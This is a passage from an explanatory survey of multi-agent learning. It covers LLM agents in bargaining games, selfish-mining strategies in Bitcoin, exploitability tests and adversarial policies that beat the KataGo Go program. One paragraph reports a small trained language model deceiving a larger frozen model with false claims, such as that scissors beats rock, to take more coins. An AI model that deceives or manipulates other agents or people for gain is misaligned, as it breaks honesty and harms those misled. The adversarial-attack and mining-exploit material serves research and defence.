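The rule maximises the total that it receives, so it leads the agents to the outcome where agent 1 defects and agent 2 cooperates. Agent 1 earns 0.8 instead of 0.5. Agent 2 cannot detect the deception because it never sees agent 1's payoffs. Shah and Marden also showed that no rule of this type can guarantee the best total in every such game if one agent, without being strategic, always repeats a single action or acts at random. They suggest that a robust rule may have to let agents communicate or coordinate.

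### Language models

Most of these experiments use agents that start from random policies. Language models start with habits learned from human text and from training to be helpful, so they might cooperate from the start and keep cooperating. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues tested this in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) by applying independent reinforcement learning to open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families in three games. Every model ended up playing greedily.

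Their most elaborate game is Trust-and-Split. In each round two agents divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 to one agent and 1 to the other, depending on the agents' hidden rock-paper-scissors hands. The agents exchange one message each and then submit their demands. If they tell the truth and give all the coins to the agent who values them more, each averages 50 per round. If both demand everything, each averages 27.5. Independent learners usually reported their hands honestly and then demanded all the coins anyway.

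A trained agent can also exploit a much larger model that stays fixed. Piche and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, at its low reasoning setting and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against it. The frozen model really is non-strategic, so training against it is an ordinary single-agent problem. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to win more than its share. Sometimes it claimed that scissors beats rock and that it therefore valued the coins more, and the larger model accepted the claim.

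Piche and colleagues then tried a shaping method called Advantage Alignment, which is much cheaper than LOLA for large networks. An action's advantage, $A_t$, is how much better it turned out than the agent's average from that point. Agent 1 replaces its own advantage in the learning update with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\, A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{t-k} A^1_k,$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the effect. If agent 1 has done well recently, the sum is positive and training reinforces actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has done badly, training reinforces actions that hurt agent 2. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split. The greedy agents come from independent learning, and the cooperators come from training on the sum of both agents' rewards.

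| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator | Cooperator | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperator | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperator | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The Advantage Alignment agents lose little to greedy agents and cooperate fairly well with one another. When Piche and colleagues trained new agents against a frozen copy, the new agents learned to cooperate because the frozen agent punished anything else. Without the extra term ($\beta = 0$), all runs turned greedy. Training against a store of earlier versions also mattered in one of the simpler games, since agents that train only with their latest copy can adapt too closely to it. Researchers measure this problem as joint-policy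 correlation.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with the same settings on a different model, Olmo3 7B, broke down and produced malformed text. Each agent also needs the other's advantages during training, though not afterwards.

### Cooperation through mutual extortion

Shaping methods usually build in some account of how the rival learns, or separate the agents into fast naive learners and slow strategic ones. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) does neither. Its agents are small recurrent networks that take as input the whole history of a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs are those used above plus 2, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 and mutual defection 0. Each agent plays half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple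 opponent with randomly drawn probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents are not told which kind of opponent they are playing.

Trained in this way, the agents converged to cooperation with both of the learning algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried, in results averaged over ten random seeds. If the agents knew their opponents' identities, or never met the random opponents, they converged to defection. The researchers explain this by training the agents in stages:

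1. An agent trained only against random opponents learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply. It was thus a kind of naive learner within a single game, although its network weights did not change.
2. Weis and colleagues froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion. With one algorithm it earned about 1.25 per round, more than mutual cooperation pays, and with the other about 0.9.
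3. They then let two extorters play and train against each other, and both became more cooperative.

The 5/7 strategy shows how the last stage can work. For every unit of payoff that its rival gives up by cooperating, an extorter gives back about 1.43. If both agents extort, each can raise its payoff by cooperating more, so both move towards full cooperation. Random opponents sustain this process because agents must keep reading and adapting to whoever they meet, and others can shape an agent that adapts. An agent that knows its opponent's identity doesn't need to adapt during the game, which may be why cooperation disappeared in that condition.

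The staged experiment was less stable with the standard algorithm, A2C. Pairs of extorters at first moved towards cooperation, but with some random seeds they later fell back to defection. Weis and colleagues argue that the mechanism should carry over to large language models, which already adapt to what they read and are trained on varied data. They have not tested this, and language models trained only with copies of themselves became greedy in experiments by Piche and colleagues.

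### Who gains from naivety

Assuming that rivals are naive learners has different effects from being one. LOLA agents and extorters assume that a rival will adapt to them, and they use this to their advantage. The naive learner adapts, and whether this hurts it depends on what it would have earned otherwise. The table lists the cases where the researchers report the naive learner's payoff or where it follows from the rules of the game. Payoffs are comparable within a row but not between rows.

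| Game | Source | Naive learner's payoff when all are naive | When one rival is strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma, gradient learners | Foerster and colleagues | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| Three agents with aligned interests | Arslantas and colleagues | 0.159 | 0.240 |
| Three agents, one opposed to the other two | Arslantas and colleagues | 0.147 | 0.081 |
| Two agents with exactly opposed interests | Arslantas and colleagues | −0.447 | −0.534 |
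| Prisoner's dilemma, rule that maximises the total | Shah and Marden | 0.5 | 0 |

Strategic opponents helped naive learners that shared their interests or would otherwise have been stuck in mutual defection, but hurt those that had opposing interests or were already cooperating. So the case that naivety leads to cooperation is strongest in repeated dilemmas where independent learning would fail and each agent can punish the other. Almost all the evidence for it comes from two-agent games of this kind.

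Agents that treat their rivals as fixed can also reach cooperative outcomes without any shaping. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, study agents that each hold a belief about the others' fixed policies and play a slightly noisy best response to it. Each agent periodically tests its belief against its observations and draws a new one if the test fails. It sometimes draws a new belief even after a successful test, more often when its earnings are low. The lowest-earning agent is therefore the most likely to disrupt the current arrangement, and in the long run the group spends nearly all its time at approximate equilibria that are as good as possible for the worst-off agent.

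This result holds only if every agent follows the rule, and it leaves out effects on anyone outside the group. Wang and Wu prove that firms that repeatedly choose their output end up colluding if they remember enough, are patient and can observe one another accurately, and that identical firms can then come arbitrarily close to monopoly profits. In the earlier output game with two firms, full collusion would raise each firm's profit from 1/9 to 1/8 and the price buyers pay from 1/3 to 1/2.

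## Bitcoin miners who each assume the others are honest

Bitcoin mining is the best-measured case of the benign-rivals approximation. Bitcoin's rules specify the benign policy, so researchers don't have to guess it. They have computed the best reply to miners who follow the rules, and a few have then modeled competition among several strategic miners.

### Selfish mining

Bitcoin keeps its record of payments in a chain of blocks. Miners race to solve a puzzle, and whoever solves it first may add the next block and collect a reward in bitcoins. A miner's chance of finding the next block equals its share of the total computing power. Miners are supposed to publish each new block at once and build on the longest chain they know, or on the one they received first if two are equally long. Blocks that end up off the longest chain earn nothing. A selfish miner exploits this by keeping a new block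 secret and building on it while everyone else works on the old chain. If it gets two blocks ahead and the honest miners then find a block, it publishes both of its own. Its chain becomes the longest, and the honest block earns nothing. But the honest miners may overtake the secret branch, in which case the selfish miner loses blocks that would have earned a reward.

The attack destroys some of the attacker's own blocks as well as honest ones, so it is not profitable at first. It can become profitable later because Bitcoin resets the puzzle's difficulty after every 2,016 blocks to keep the chain growing at about one block every ten minutes. Destroying blocks therefore makes the puzzle easier, and in the long run a miner's income depends on its share of the surviving blocks. For example, suppose a miner with 30% of the power finds 30 blocks out of 100, and its attack destroys 5 of its own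 blocks and 20 honest ones. It then has 25 of the 75 surviving blocks, or a third.

### The best reply to honest miners

Eyal and Sirer described selfish mining in 2013 as a fixed set of rules, now known as basic selfish mining. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) looked for the best possible policy. They assumed that all other miners are honest, which makes those miners part of the environment and leaves a single-agent problem.

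The state records how many blocks the attacker has built since its secret branch left the public chain, how many the honest miners have built since then, and whether a tie is possible or already under way. After each new block, the attacker chooses one of four actions:

- **Adopt:** give up the secret branch and build on the public chain.
- **Override:** publish just enough blocks to overtake the public chain.
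- **Match:** answer a new honest block by publishing a branch of equal length.
- **Wait:** publish nothing and keep mining.

A match splits the honest miners between the two branches. Let $f$ be the fraction of honest computing power held by miners who receive the attacker's branch first and build on it. A well-connected attacker has a high $f$.

The attacker wants to maximise its share of the accepted blocks, which is a ratio, but the standard methods maximise a sum. Sapirshtein and colleagues therefore guess the best achievable share, $\rho$, and solve a modified problem in which the attacker gains $1-\rho$ for each of its own accepted blocks and loses $\rho$ for each honest one. If it gets 3 blocks out of 10 and $\rho = 0.3$, the total is $3 \times 0.7 - 7 \times 0.3 = 0$. If the best policy for the modified problem averages exactly zero, the guess is right and that policy also maximises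 the attacker's share. If it averages more, the guess was too low, so a simple search finds the right value.

Basic selfish mining beats honest mining for a miner with more than a third of the computing power when $f = 0$, and more than 25% when $f = 1/2$. The optimal policy lowers the 25% threshold to about 23.2%. Sapirshtein and colleagues describe its gains over the basic strategy as relatively small. They also prove that an attacker with power $p$ can get no more than $p/(1-p)$ of the rewards, because each of its blocks can displace at most one honest block. A miner with 30% of the power and $f = 1/2$ gets 32.7% of the rewards from basic selfish mining, and no policy could give it more than 42.9%.

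For a miner below the threshold size, honest mining is a best reply to honest miners. If every miner is below it, everyone mining honestly is an equilibrium and the approximation is exact. Above the threshold, the approximation predicts that every strategic miner will mine selfishly, which may be wrong. The threshold depends on the assumption that blocks spread instantly. Sapirshtein and colleagues show that when blocks take time to spread, a miner of any size can gain by sometimes deviating from honest mining.

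### Why a second strategic miner breaks the method

Suppose Alice has two secret blocks and the honest miners have just published one. If everyone else is honest, she can publish both blocks and be sure of two rewards. But if another selfish miner, Bob, has three secret blocks that start from the same point, he can publish them and wipe out hers. Perešíni, Hladký and colleagues (2026), in *Selfish Mining in Multi-Attacker Scenarios*, call this a cascading release. So whether Alice should publish depends on blocks she cannot see.

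She can only infer Bob's blocks from what has happened so far, so her policy has to take the history into account. Hou, Zhou and colleagues, in *SquirRL* (2021), estimate the storage that an exact solution needs at the order of

$$(|S|\,T)^{t_0+2}\,|A|$$

numbers, where $|S|$ is the number of possible block trees, $T$ is the number of time values, $|A|$ is the number of actions, and $t_0$ is the number of past observations that Alice uses. With 1,000 trees, 10 time values and 4 actions, an agent without memory needs about $4 \times 10^8$ numbers. If it remembers five observations, it needs about $4 \times 10^{28}$. If Bob is learning too, Alice's problem is also non-stationary.

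If Bob's policy stays fixed, approximate solutions are still possible. Bai, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Blockchain Mining with Multiple Selfish Miners*, computed a nearly optimal policy for Alice when Bob uses basic selfish mining. Alice can observe only five of the state's ten components, so she plans from a belief about the rest, which she updates as blocks appear. Her policy earned almost as much as one that could see Bob's secret blocks.

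The best reply to a selfish miner can look different from selfish mining. When Bob had 34% of the mining power and neither miner held more than two secret blocks, Alice needed 29.44% for basic selfish mining to be profitable, but only about 2% with the nearly optimal policy. Bai and colleagues explain that a small Alice mines honestly most of the time, but in a tie she sticks with the branch that contains her own blocks. Bob then wins fewer ties, and both Alice and the honest miners gain at his expense.

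### SquirRL: learned policies in place of exact solutions

Hou and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning in a simulation of Bitcoin, so they didn't have to store the whole problem. They began with one strategic miner among honest ones, where they could compare the result with the known optimum. With $f = 1/2$, the network learned to mine honestly when the strategic miner had less than 25% of the computing power. Above 25%, the miner's share of the rewards was within 1% of the share under the optimal policy.

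They then put two strategic miners of equal power in the simulation with an honest party that had the rest. One strategic miner used the optimal policy of Sapirshtein and colleagues. The other either used the same policy or learned its own. Its reward was

$$(1-p)\,x - p\,y,$$

where $p$ is its power, $x$ is the number of blocks it had accepted, and $y$ is the number that everyone else did. The total is positive exactly when the miner gets more than its fair share. If the copied policy were an equilibrium, learning could not improve on it.

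#### A flaw in the order of moves

In their first model, Hou and colleagues followed earlier work and made the honest party part of the environment, so the strategic miners saw the honest party's move before choosing their own. Cryptographers call such an attacker a rushing adversary and use it as a worst case, since extra information should help the attacker.

Each strategic miner in this experiment had between 5% and 45% of the mining power. The learned policy did at least as well as the copied policy at every level, but at 20% it earned slightly less than a fair share. Even a strategic miner that followed the honest rules earned less than the honest party, because it had to act after the honest party.

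Hou and colleagues use a small voting game to show that this problem also arises outside Bitcoin. A, B and C each vote 0 or 1. A votes at random, and C's reward is the number of votes for the winning option. If B and C both see A's vote first, B can always vote the opposite way. The winning option then gets exactly two votes, so C earns 2 however it votes. If nobody sees A's vote and B and C also vote at random, all three agree a quarter of the time, so C earns $\tfrac34 \times 2 + \tfrac14 \times 3 = 2.25$. C does worse when both see A's vote because B can use it; if only C saw it, C could ignore it and lose nothing.

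The revised model makes the honest party a separate agent with a fixed policy. Miners find a block only on every fourth turn, and the honest party publishes on the turn after finding one. Attackers have time to react before the next block, as they usually would in reality, and they can also imitate an honest miner exactly. Planning is harder in this model because rewards are further apart, so Hou and colleagues also changed the training.

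| | First model | Revised model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest party | Part of the environment | Separate agent with a fixed policy |
| Turns per block | 1 | 4 |
| Training episodes | 532,000 | About 2 million |
| Steps per training batch | 524,288 | 1,048,576 |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | 0.997 |

The higher discount factor lengthens the effective horizon from 100 turns to 333, which is about 83 blocks in the revised model. Hou and colleagues also gradually raised the number of turns per block during training.

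The researchers deliberately biased the miners towards selfish play to look for weaknesses in the protocol. Between episodes 500,000 and 1.6 million, a miner received a bonus each time it waited instead of publishing, and this bonus fell from 0.075 to 0.02. Many episodes also began partway through a contest between miners using the copied optimal policy, so the learners often started with secret branches already in place.

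#### Two strategic miners

In the revised model, both the learned and the copied policy earned more than a fair share against a rival using the copied policy, and the learned policy earned more than the copied one. Hou and colleagues plotted results for miners with about 10% to nearly 50% of the mining power each. The miners earned at most about 4 percentage points more than their fair share, and this excess shrank towards zero as the honest party's power did.

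The copied policy is therefore not an equilibrium. This holds even if the learned policy is not the best one available, because the deviation gain is positive whenever any policy earns more against the copied one. Finding a better policy would only increase the measured gain.

Copying also caused a problem that we saw in the letter-matching game. For mining powers between 15% and 30%, several policies sometimes earned the same against honest miners, and the solver could return any of them. One of these policies behaves honestly when everyone else is honest, but waits in a situation where an honest miner would adopt the public chain. This difference affects rewards against another selfish miner, so the copied policy's rewards jumped up and down as the power changed, depending on which policy the solver returned.

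#### Three strategic miners

Hou and colleagues next trained three strategic miners of equal power against one another. Each had a follower fraction of a third, the largest possible for three equal miners. Their results plot power per miner from 0 to 50%, though three equal miners can have at most a third each. None of the miners did better than honest mining, and they learned to mine honestly despite the bias towards selfish play.

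Their learning curves are for three miners with 17.33% of the mining power each, which leaves 48% for the honest party. After about 100 rounds of training, one miner began to match more often, lost reward, and soon went back to honest play. Hou and colleagues write that the experiments "suggest (but do not prove)" that honest mining is an equilibrium for three equal strategic miners. A preprint, *SquirRL* (2019), had suggested the same for three or more. The final version drops the claim for more than three and gives an example of why equal power matters. If one miner has 40% of the power and two others have 0.001% each, the first faces almost the same problem as a lone attacker with 40%, for whom selfish mining is profitable.

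Finding no profitable deviation is weaker evidence than finding one, since the learners may have missed one that exists. The method's success in recovering a known equilibrium in another mining game is some reason to trust it. In that game, two mining pools, groups of miners who share their rewards, each decide how much mining power to send into the other pool to sabotage it. According to the preprint, the learned strategies and rewards came within 0.01 of the equilibrium after a million episodes. But that game lasts one step and has no hidden blocks, so it is much easier than selfish mining.

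### Miners with a short list of strategies

Marmolejo-Cossío, Brigham and colleagues (2019) kept the problem manageable in *Competing (Semi)-Selfish Miners in Bitcoin* by studying semi-selfish mining, in which a miner never holds a secret branch longer than two blocks. The number of states is then small enough to calculate each miner's share exactly, even with several selfish miners.

Bai and colleagues did a similar calculation for basic selfish mining with a limit on the number of secret blocks. Here are their thresholds when all the selfish miners have equal power and may hold up to four secret blocks. The last column multiplies the threshold by the number of miners.

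| Selfish miners | Power each needs to profit | Combined power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| 2 | 21.48% | 43% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 62% |
| 8 | 11% | 88% |

Each selfish miner therefore needs less power when there are more of them. Bai and colleagues attribute this mainly to the shrinking share of honest miners, who find it harder to keep up with the secret branches. Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues also found a threshold as low as 11% for eight semi-selfish miners. Perešíni and colleagues report similar thresholds from earlier simulations of basic selfish mining, with 21% each for two attackers, 15% for five and 12% for seven.

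A threshold of this kind compares a world in which all the strategic miners are selfish with one in which they are all honest. It does not tell us whether one miner would want to switch alone. Bai and colleagues' formulas for miners who hold at most two secret blocks let us check both. Take two strategic miners with 30% of the power each, an honest crowd with 40%, and ties that divide the other miners evenly. If an honest strategic miner gets its proportional part of the honest blocks, a miner's share of the rewards is:

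| | Rival honest | Rival selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | 30.0% | 30.3% |
| **Selfish** | 29.2% | 30.7% |

Both being honest is an equilibrium, because a miner who becomes selfish alone sees its share of the rewards drop to 29.2%. Both being selfish is also an equilibrium, because a miner who returns to honesty drops from 30.7% to 30.3%. The second equilibrium is better for the two strategic miners and worse for the crowd, which gets 38.7% of the rewards for 40% of the work. If these were the only two strategies, miners using the benign-rivals approximation would both choose honesty and never reach the equilibrium in which both are selfish.

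Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues found the same pattern in their model when both miners have roughly 20% to 27% of the power. In other ranges, they found that a miner would gain by being the only selfish one but would earn less than its honest earnings if a larger rival became selfish too. In that case, the benign-rivals approximation wrongly predicts a gain.

Leelavimolsilp, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Selfish Mining in Proof-of-Work Blockchain with Multiple Miners*, simulated up to nine miners who either always mined selfishly or chose whichever of honest and basic selfish mining paid more. Adding always-selfish miners generally made selfish mining more effective, but adding miners who could choose made the system more robust, because most small miners did better by being honest. When indifferent miners chose honesty, no miner with less than 30% of the mining power mined selfishly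 at equilibrium.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies with restricted strategies find that competition between selfish miners makes selfish mining easier, while SquirRL's three learners gave it up. The results differ partly because they address different questions. Bai and colleagues ask how much power selfish miners need before they all do better than if everyone mined honestly. SquirRL's learners each adjust their own policy, so they can settle on honest mining even if all three would gain by being selfish together. The example with 30% each has two equilibria, and two learners that started near honest mining would have no incentive to leave it.

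Whether a policy counts as an equilibrium also depends on which strategies are permitted. Against a rival using the copied optimal policy, a SquirRL miner did better with the copied policy than with honest mining. Hou and colleagues point out that if those had been the only two choices, they might have concluded that the copied policy was an equilibrium. It was not, because a third policy did better still. They argue that the same objection applies to the semi-selfish equilibria of Marmolejo-Cossío and colleagues. Bai and colleagues' result for a 34% selfish miner supports this, since a rival with a wider choice of actions can profit from that miner even if the rival has very little mining power.

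SquirRL's timing also differs from that of many earlier models, in which attackers respond to an honest block within the same step. That order of moves distorted SquirRL's first results. Sapirshtein and colleagues let the attacker win over a fraction of all the other miners' power in a tie. In SquirRL, only the honest party's power divides this way, and rival strategic miners choose which branch to support.

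This difference in ties may explain an oddity in the three-miner result. Universal honesty is an equilibrium only if no miner can gain by being the only selfish one, which is the single-agent question. With $f = 1/2$, selfish mining doesn't pay for a miner with 17.33% of the power, so the published learning curves agree with the older theory. But for a miner with 30%, even basic selfish mining would raise its share to 32.7%, and universal honesty would not be an equilibrium. SquirRL's miners found no such gain. With three miners at 30% each, the honest party has only 10% of the power, so an attacker can win over few supporters in a tie, and that may be enough to remove the gain. If it isn't, the learners missed a profitable policy. Hou and colleagues do not give learning curves for miners of that size.

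Competition between several strategic miners is still an open problem, according to *Survey on Strategic Mining in Blockchain* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2025). The survey lists nine studies that give the share of mining power an attacker needs to profit. Eight of the figures are for a single attacker, and the ninth is from the semi-selfish model. The survey also cites a 2022 proof that honest mining remains an equilibrium in one mining game while attackers have less than 33% of the power, and it says that the kind of model used in SquirRL has trouble scaling to more miners. The 2026 simulations by Perešíni and colleagues cover many attackers and three protocols, but every attacker in them follows basic selfish mining.

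### The worst case is not a forecast

Hou and colleagues call a single strategic miner facing honest ones the most powerful possible adversary. One attacker with the combined mining power of several could run all their policies itself, whatever they are, keeping a separate secret branch for each, and take just as much from the honest miners. It could probably take more, since it would know where all the secret blocks were and would never need to destroy its own. Leelavimolsilp and colleagues make the same argument when they describe one selfish miner as a coalition of all the selfish miners. Sapirshtein and colleagues prove that a lone attacker never needs more than one secret branch, so their small decision problem already covers all these possibilities.

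A protocol designer can therefore find a limit on the damage that any group of attackers could do by solving one single-agent problem, in which a lone attacker has the group's combined power. The falling thresholds in Bai and colleagues' table are consistent with the worst-case argument. Two miners at their threshold have 43% of the power between them, and a lone attacker with 43% would take much more than they do. Four or eight miners at their thresholds have a majority, and a lone attacker with a majority can take every reward.

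The lone attacker also needs to be as well connected as the group. When two attackers and the honest miners all publish branches of equal length, Bai and colleagues assume that each branch attracts one third of the honest power. The attackers together therefore attract two thirds, while a lone attacker with $f = 1/2$ attracts only half. Setting $f = 1$ is safe but makes the limit very pessimistic.

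The worst-case argument limits how much the honest miners can lose, but it does not predict what competing attackers will do, because they don't share information or rewards and each is willing to destroy another's blocks. Hou and colleagues note that their three-miner result is consistent with the lack of observed selfish mining up to then, but that other causes may be responsible. One possible cause is the delay before the attack becomes profitable. Bai and colleagues calculate that two basic selfish miners with 22% of the mining power each would have to wait 51 difficulty adjustments, or 714 days, to profit. With 33% each, they would wait 70 days.

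Competition also limits the reward itself, because all the miners' shares add up to 100%. Suppose two strategic miners have 45% of the power each and honest miners have the remaining 10%. With $f = 1/2$, a strategic miner who assumes the rival is honest would expect to earn 68% of the rewards from basic selfish mining, and at least as much from the optimal policy. But if both miners use the same policy, they can't average more than 50% each, even if the honest miners get nothing. Any policy forecast to earn at least 68% would therefore fall short by at least 18 percentage points on average.

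## Testing trained agents against rivals they did not train with

SquirRL trained a new miner against the copied mining policy and found that the new miner earned more, so the copied policy was exploitable. The same test works for any set of trained policies. It is the usual way to estimate a deviation gain when the policies are neural networks and the game is too large to solve exactly.

### Training a fresh best response

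Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, describe the method for two-player games with opposed rewards, but it carries over to any Markov game. For each agent $i$ in a joint policy $\pi$:

1. Freeze the policies of all the other agents.
2. Train a new policy, $\hat\pi_i$, by reinforcement learning to earn as much as possible for agent $i$ against them.
3. Play many games with $\hat\pi_i$ and many with agent $i$'s old policy, against the same frozen rivals.
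4. Subtract the old average from the new one.

The result estimates the left-hand side of

$$V_i^{(\hat\pi_i,\, \pi_{-i})}(s_0) - V_i^{\pi}(s_0) \;\le\; G_i(\pi).$$

The inequality holds because the true deviation gain $G_i$ is a maximum over all policies, and $\hat\pi_i$ is only one of them. A large measured gain therefore proves that the agents are far from equilibrium, but a small one may only mean that the learner was weak.

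To check how much a learner misses, Timbers and colleagues froze simple poker players whose true exploitability they could calculate. They compared the learner with local best response, an older poker method that looks a short way ahead and assumes the opponent will call every bet after that. The table gives the share of the true gain that each method found in two-player Texas hold'em.

| Frozen player | Learned best response | Local best response |
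|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |

Each method missed about a third of the gain against one of the players. Both figures are lower bounds, so we can run both methods and keep the larger one, which here is never below 98.9% of the gain.

Timbers and colleagues trained their own chess version of AlphaZero, a program that learns by playing itself. A fresh learner could exploit the version saved after 50,000 training batches, but not those saved after 100,000 or more. They think the learner had nothing to learn from because it never won a game at first. Better replies to the finished program almost certainly existed, since it could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

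*NashDreamer* (Holeček and Lisý, 2026) trains ten learners in each seat and keeps the best, because a single learner may do badly by chance. Each learner gets 3,000 training steps and plays 100,000 evaluation games. If a game pays between −1 and 1, chance shifts each average payoff by only about 0.003, so choosing the best of ten hardly inflates the estimate. The paper calls the result a "budgeted lower bound" and compares only policies tested with the same budget, since more training might find a larger gain.

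Such estimates can distinguish policies that look equal in direct play. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, the total measured gain was 0.17 against NashDreamer's policies and 0.36 against those from the same learning algorithm without NashDreamer's learned model of the game. Yet NashDreamer's policies won no more often when the two kinds played each other. Timbers and colleagues similarly found that, in a small poker game, a near-equilibrium policy won only 30% of what a best response could have won from a badly trained agent. According to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), scoring agents against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that exploit those opponents' quirks but are easy to exploit themselves.

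The estimate can also track one agent's progress during training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied it to a program that plays Liar's Poker. The trained exploiter won about 1.0 per round against a version with 10,000 training steps and about 0.25 against much later versions. The program had probably improved a good deal, but an ideal exploiter might still win more than 0.25 against the later versions.

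These tests take a lot of computation. For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues used 68 of Google's specialised AI chips for a day. In the small poker game, computing an exact best response took 30 microseconds and learning one took 150 seconds, so learning makes sense only when the exact calculation is infeasible.

Showing that a deviation gain is small requires an upper bound, which a trained rival cannot supply. Gemp, Haupt and colleagues (2025), in *Convex Markov Games*, derive one for a class of games that includes ordinary Markov games:

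$$\text{deviation gain of agent } i \;\le\; \tau \log(|S||A_i|) + \sqrt{2}\,\lVert g_i \rVert.$$

Here the gain is in reward per step, and $\tau$ is the size of a small bonus for random behaviour. The vector $g_i$ measures how fast agent $i$'s reward plus the bonus would rise if the agent changed how often it takes each action in each state, within what the game allows. With ten states, five actions and $\tau = 0.01$, the bound is 0.039 when $g_i$ is zero. Calculating $g_i$ requires the full table of transition probabilities, so the bound is not usable for a game like Go.

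### Pairing agents from separate runs

A cheaper test needs no extra learner. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of independent learners several times, changing only the random seed. They then paired agent 1 from one run with agent 2 from another. If $\bar D$ is the average reward of pairs that trained together and $\bar O$ that of pairs from separate runs, the proportional loss is

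$$R_- = \frac{\bar D - \bar O}{\bar D}.$$

Lanctot and colleagues call the effect joint-policy correlation. In their games, two agents moved around a grid for 1,000 steps and saw only the area near them. In laser tag, an agent scored a point by hitting the other twice with a beam. In gathering, which had no beam, each agent collected apples that grew back at a fixed rate. In pathfinding, both agents scored once each had reached its destination.

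| Game | Trained together | Trained separately | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2% |

In laser tag, an agent can score only by finding the other agent, so its policy comes to depend on the habits of its training partner. It earns less against a new rival, whose habits differ. The loss is larger on the large map, where an agent sees less of the whole and relies more on what it expects the other agent to do. In gathering, apples grow back no matter who takes them, so an agent can do well without predicting its rival. In the terms of the earlier error bounds, each rival has little influence on the agent's reward.

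This loss is a forecast error, where the forecast is the reward an agent earned with its training partner. It can be large when the deviation gain is zero. In the letter-matching game, suppose half the runs settle on A and half on B. Each pair trained together is at an equilibrium worth 10 to each agent, but agents paired across runs average about 5, a loss of 50%. The loss can also be zero when the deviation gain is large. If every run of rock-paper-scissors ended with both agents playing rock, agents would do as well with strangers as with their training partners, but either agent could win every game by switching to paper.

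### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot and colleagues proposed to reduce the loss by training each agent against a growing pool of rivals. Their method, policy-space response oracles, works as follows:

1. Give each agent a pool that contains one simple policy, such as random play.
2. Play every combination of pooled policies and record the average payoffs in a table.
3. Treat the table as a one-shot game in which choosing an action means choosing a policy from the pool, and compute a mixture of policies for each agent.
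4. For each agent, train a new policy against rivals who draw their policies from their mixtures.
5. Add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2.

The first round is the benign-rivals approximation, with the rivals playing randomly. Suppose the mixtures are equilibria of the table and the best responses are exact. Then, once no new policy earns more than the mixtures do, the mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game. Stopping earlier gives a result between the benign-rivals approximation and an equilibrium.

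Hawk-dove shows this method's advantage over repeated best responses, which alternate between hawk and dove forever. Starting from dove, the method first adds hawk. The table then covers the whole game, and its symmetric equilibrium plays each policy half the time. No policy earns more than 0.5 against that mixture, so the method stops. Changing step 3 to put all the weight on the newest policy gives the level-k procedure, and using equal weights gives fictitious play.

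Each round requires a new training run for every agent. With ten policies per agent, the table has 100 entries for two agents and 100,000 for five, and estimating each entry takes many simulated games. In the worst case the pools must grow to include every policy, as in rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium uses all three actions. If the agents' rewards are not exactly opposed, finding an equilibrium of the table is PPAD-complete.

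Lanctot and colleagues therefore also built a version that needs less storage. It trains a fixed number of levels at the same time and does not use the table. Its storage grows with the square of the number of agents and the square of the number of levels, but each level trains against slightly outdated copies of the others. With ten levels, the loss in laser tag fell from 34% to 6% on the smallest map and from 72% to 15% on the largest. On the largest map, the loss was 16% with five levels and 25% with three.

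This robustness reduces performance where agents don't need it. In pathfinding, pairs trained together with the new method scored 90, compared with 109 for independent learners. In a small poker game, the pool methods won more from fixed opponents than an implementation of fictitious play did, but were more exploitable.

These results date from 2017, and later comparisons have been less favourable to the pool methods. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in five large adversarial games with hidden information. Over more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play or on growing pools did no better than generic policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its reward. The comparison covers exploitability in adversarial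 games, so it does not show how best to prepare agents for unfamiliar partners in games that also require coordination.

### Strong Go programs

KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a fresh-learner test in which researchers froze KataGo and trained adversaries against it, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversaries won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. A copy of KataGo would win half its games against the original, so the measured deviation gain is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. The adversaries lose to amateur players, so a tournament among Go programs and people would rank them near the bottom and would not reveal KataGo's weakness.

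In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, checking in each case whether a newly trained adversary could still win.

| Defence | Result against a new or retrained adversary |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from known attacks to KataGo's training | The original adversary never won, but won 92% of games after further training |
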